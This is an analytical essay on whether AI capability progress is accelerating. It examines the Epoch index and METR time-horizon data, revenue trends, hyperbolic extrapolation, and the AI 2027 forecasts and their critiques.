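In November 2026, Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index, above the earlier trend. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it a week later. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169, and the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point gain equals about four months of progress at the old rate. That margin is small for this index. Lee first reported GPT-6 Astra's score as 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks,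 but not on software engineering*, and the later three-point revision is more than half the new record's lead. Two models above the trend are also weak evidence that the trend has begun to curve upward.

### Four explanations for faster progress

AI may be speeding up its own development, but spending, training methods and the tests have changed too.

| Explanation | Expected course of progress | Evidence that would support it |
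|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | the rate keeps rising as AI improves | more progress from the same staff and computing power |
| Spending grows faster | the rate rises and falls with growth in spending | constant progress for each doubling of computing power |
| A new training method | one change to a higher rate, perhaps temporary | faster progress only where the method works well |
| Different tests | no real change | different rates for the same models on old and new tasks |

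The training method clearly explains part of the change. Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, works best when a program can check the answers. The three measures that accelerated depend mainly on programming and mathematics, where programs can do this. WeirdML showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. It gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not concentrated on. METR's November tests also included tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

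Some of this faster progress may be temporary. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold without buying more chips. Once the share reaches half, it can at most double, and after that the computing power used for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the company's total.

Revenue growth has accelerated as well, and more revenue pays for more computing power. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it, as in Hanson's sum of exponentials. The total's growth rate rises towards tenfold a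 year and can't pass it unless one of the companies speeds up.

The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's study of Anthropic. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the study found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own work probably caused most of the increase. The earlier period includes the first reasoning models, so their arrival is unlikely to explain all of the later change. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, so the case for a continuing acceleration depends on unreleased models.

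Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The speed of progress can also double without a loop gain above 1.

The best evidence for telling the explanations apart would be records of how much progress a company makes with a given amount of staff and computing power. If investment fell or stopped accelerating while progress continued to speed up, spending could not be the main cause. Running old and new models on one unchanged set of tasks would show how much of the trend comes from changes in the tests.

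### A 27-hour horizon, extended in two ways

Suppose the time horizon is 27 hours in November 2026 and the next doubling takes 3.6 months. A person works about 2,000 hours in a year, so a horizon of one working year is log2(2,000/27), or about 6.2, doublings away. If every doubling takes 3.6 months, the horizon will reach one working year about 22 months later.

If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, n doublings take

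3.6·(1 − 0.9^n)/(1 − 0.9) = 36·(1 − 0.9^n) months

With n = 6.2, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours after about 17 months. As n grows, 0.9^n approaches zero, so the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months. This is hyperbolic growth with B = 0.15.

| Months after November 2026 | Horizon if all doublings take 3.6 months | Horizon if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 86 hours | 90 hours |
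| 12 | 272 hours | 389 hours |
| 18 | 864 hours | 2,580 hours |
| 24 | 2,740 hours | 37,000 hours |
| 30 | 8,710 hours | 3.6 million hours |
| 36 | 27,600 hours | infinite |

After six months the two horizons differ by 5%, and after a year by 43%. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from about half the central estimate to more than twice it, so a single measurement could not distinguish the two curves even after a year. Fitting a curve to many models reduces random errors, but not errors from the tasks on which all the models are tested.

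More years of data would help show whether doubling times are getting shorter, but under Ord's general test, no finite series of data can show whether growth will reach a singularity.

### How a measure can become infinite

Whether progress looks exponential depends on the scale. Chess programs have gained a roughly constant number of Elo points a year, which looks linear, but Elo is the logarithm of a measure of playing strength, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that we can't say whether AI is improving exponentially without a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature. No such scale exists for AI capability. Time horizons measure the length of certain tasks, and nobody knows how much more capable a system has become when its time horizon doubles.

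Some changes of scale can hide a singularity, although taking a logarithm can't, because the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity. Ord gives the example of reliability, which engineers often measure as the average time a system runs between failures. Suppose an AI system does one-hour tasks and fails on 10% of them, and its failure rate falls by two percentage points a month. The average time between failures starts at 10 hours, rises to 12.5, 16.7, 25 and 50 over the next four months, and becomes infinite in the fifth. These numbers follow a hyperbola with B = 1, even though the success rate has only risen in a straight line from 90% to 100%.

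METR's time horizon resembles the time between failures. It would become infinite if a system succeeded more than half the time on the kind of tasks METR uses, however long they were. The system might still learn slowly from experience or lack creativity, since these tasks test neither. Ord adds that the horizon measures duration, not speed, so an infinite horizon would not by itself shorten the feedback loop in AI research.

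A score that combines many benchmarks covers more abilities but still misses some. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 percentage points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the index.

### Forecasts that assumed ever shorter doublings

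In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Its timeline model gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. The forecasters argued that a system able to do any task a person can, however long, has an infinite horizon, which doubling at a constant rate never reaches. They also thought going from one-year to two-year tasks would require fewer new skills than going from one-hour to two-hour tasks.

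In June 2025 a blogger called titotal objected that this rule almost determines the answer in advance. The doubling times always add up to ten times the first, so if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at one second or one week. The mathematics is sound. The argument from an infinite horizon shows at most that doublings must shorten at some point, and is no evidence that they already have.

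The forecasters corrected parts of their model. Around the end of 2025 they replaced it with the AI Futures Model, which put the full automation of coding a few years later than the old model had, mainly because they expected less help from AI before that point. In the new model, later doublings can still be easier than earlier ones. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), the group's recent updates again project a singularity fairly soon. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR's tasks as unrealistic, but quotes the group calling them "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

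So far, the time horizon is behind the original scenario. Naam notes that influential forecasts had AI doing tasks by 2027 that take people years. The horizon was 27 hours in November 2026, and even if each doubling took 10% less time than the last, it would be less than 600 hours at the end of 2027. Cotra's January 2026 forecast, based mostly on the older and steadier trend, came closer, with a median of 24 hours for the end of that year. By March Cotra thought this was much too low, but the best figure in November was 27 hours, on harder tasks.

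Naam also compares the forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the work their staff give to AI. Naam's figures imply that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person up to about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. An extrapolation from the Epoch Capabilities Index puts the same 80% horizon at almost 27 hours. The gap is real but probably smaller than these figures suggest. The extrapolation looks too high, because METR measured a horizon of 27 hours for 50% success, and the horizon for 80% must be shorter. Some real requests may also be impossible. If a fifth of them were, the 80% horizon would be close to zero however capable the system was.

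Mowshowitz dates the twofold speedup of research at Anthropic several months earlier than the *AI 2027* scenario did. AI can speed up research by quickly doing many short, checkable tasks, long before it can complete a year-long project by itself.
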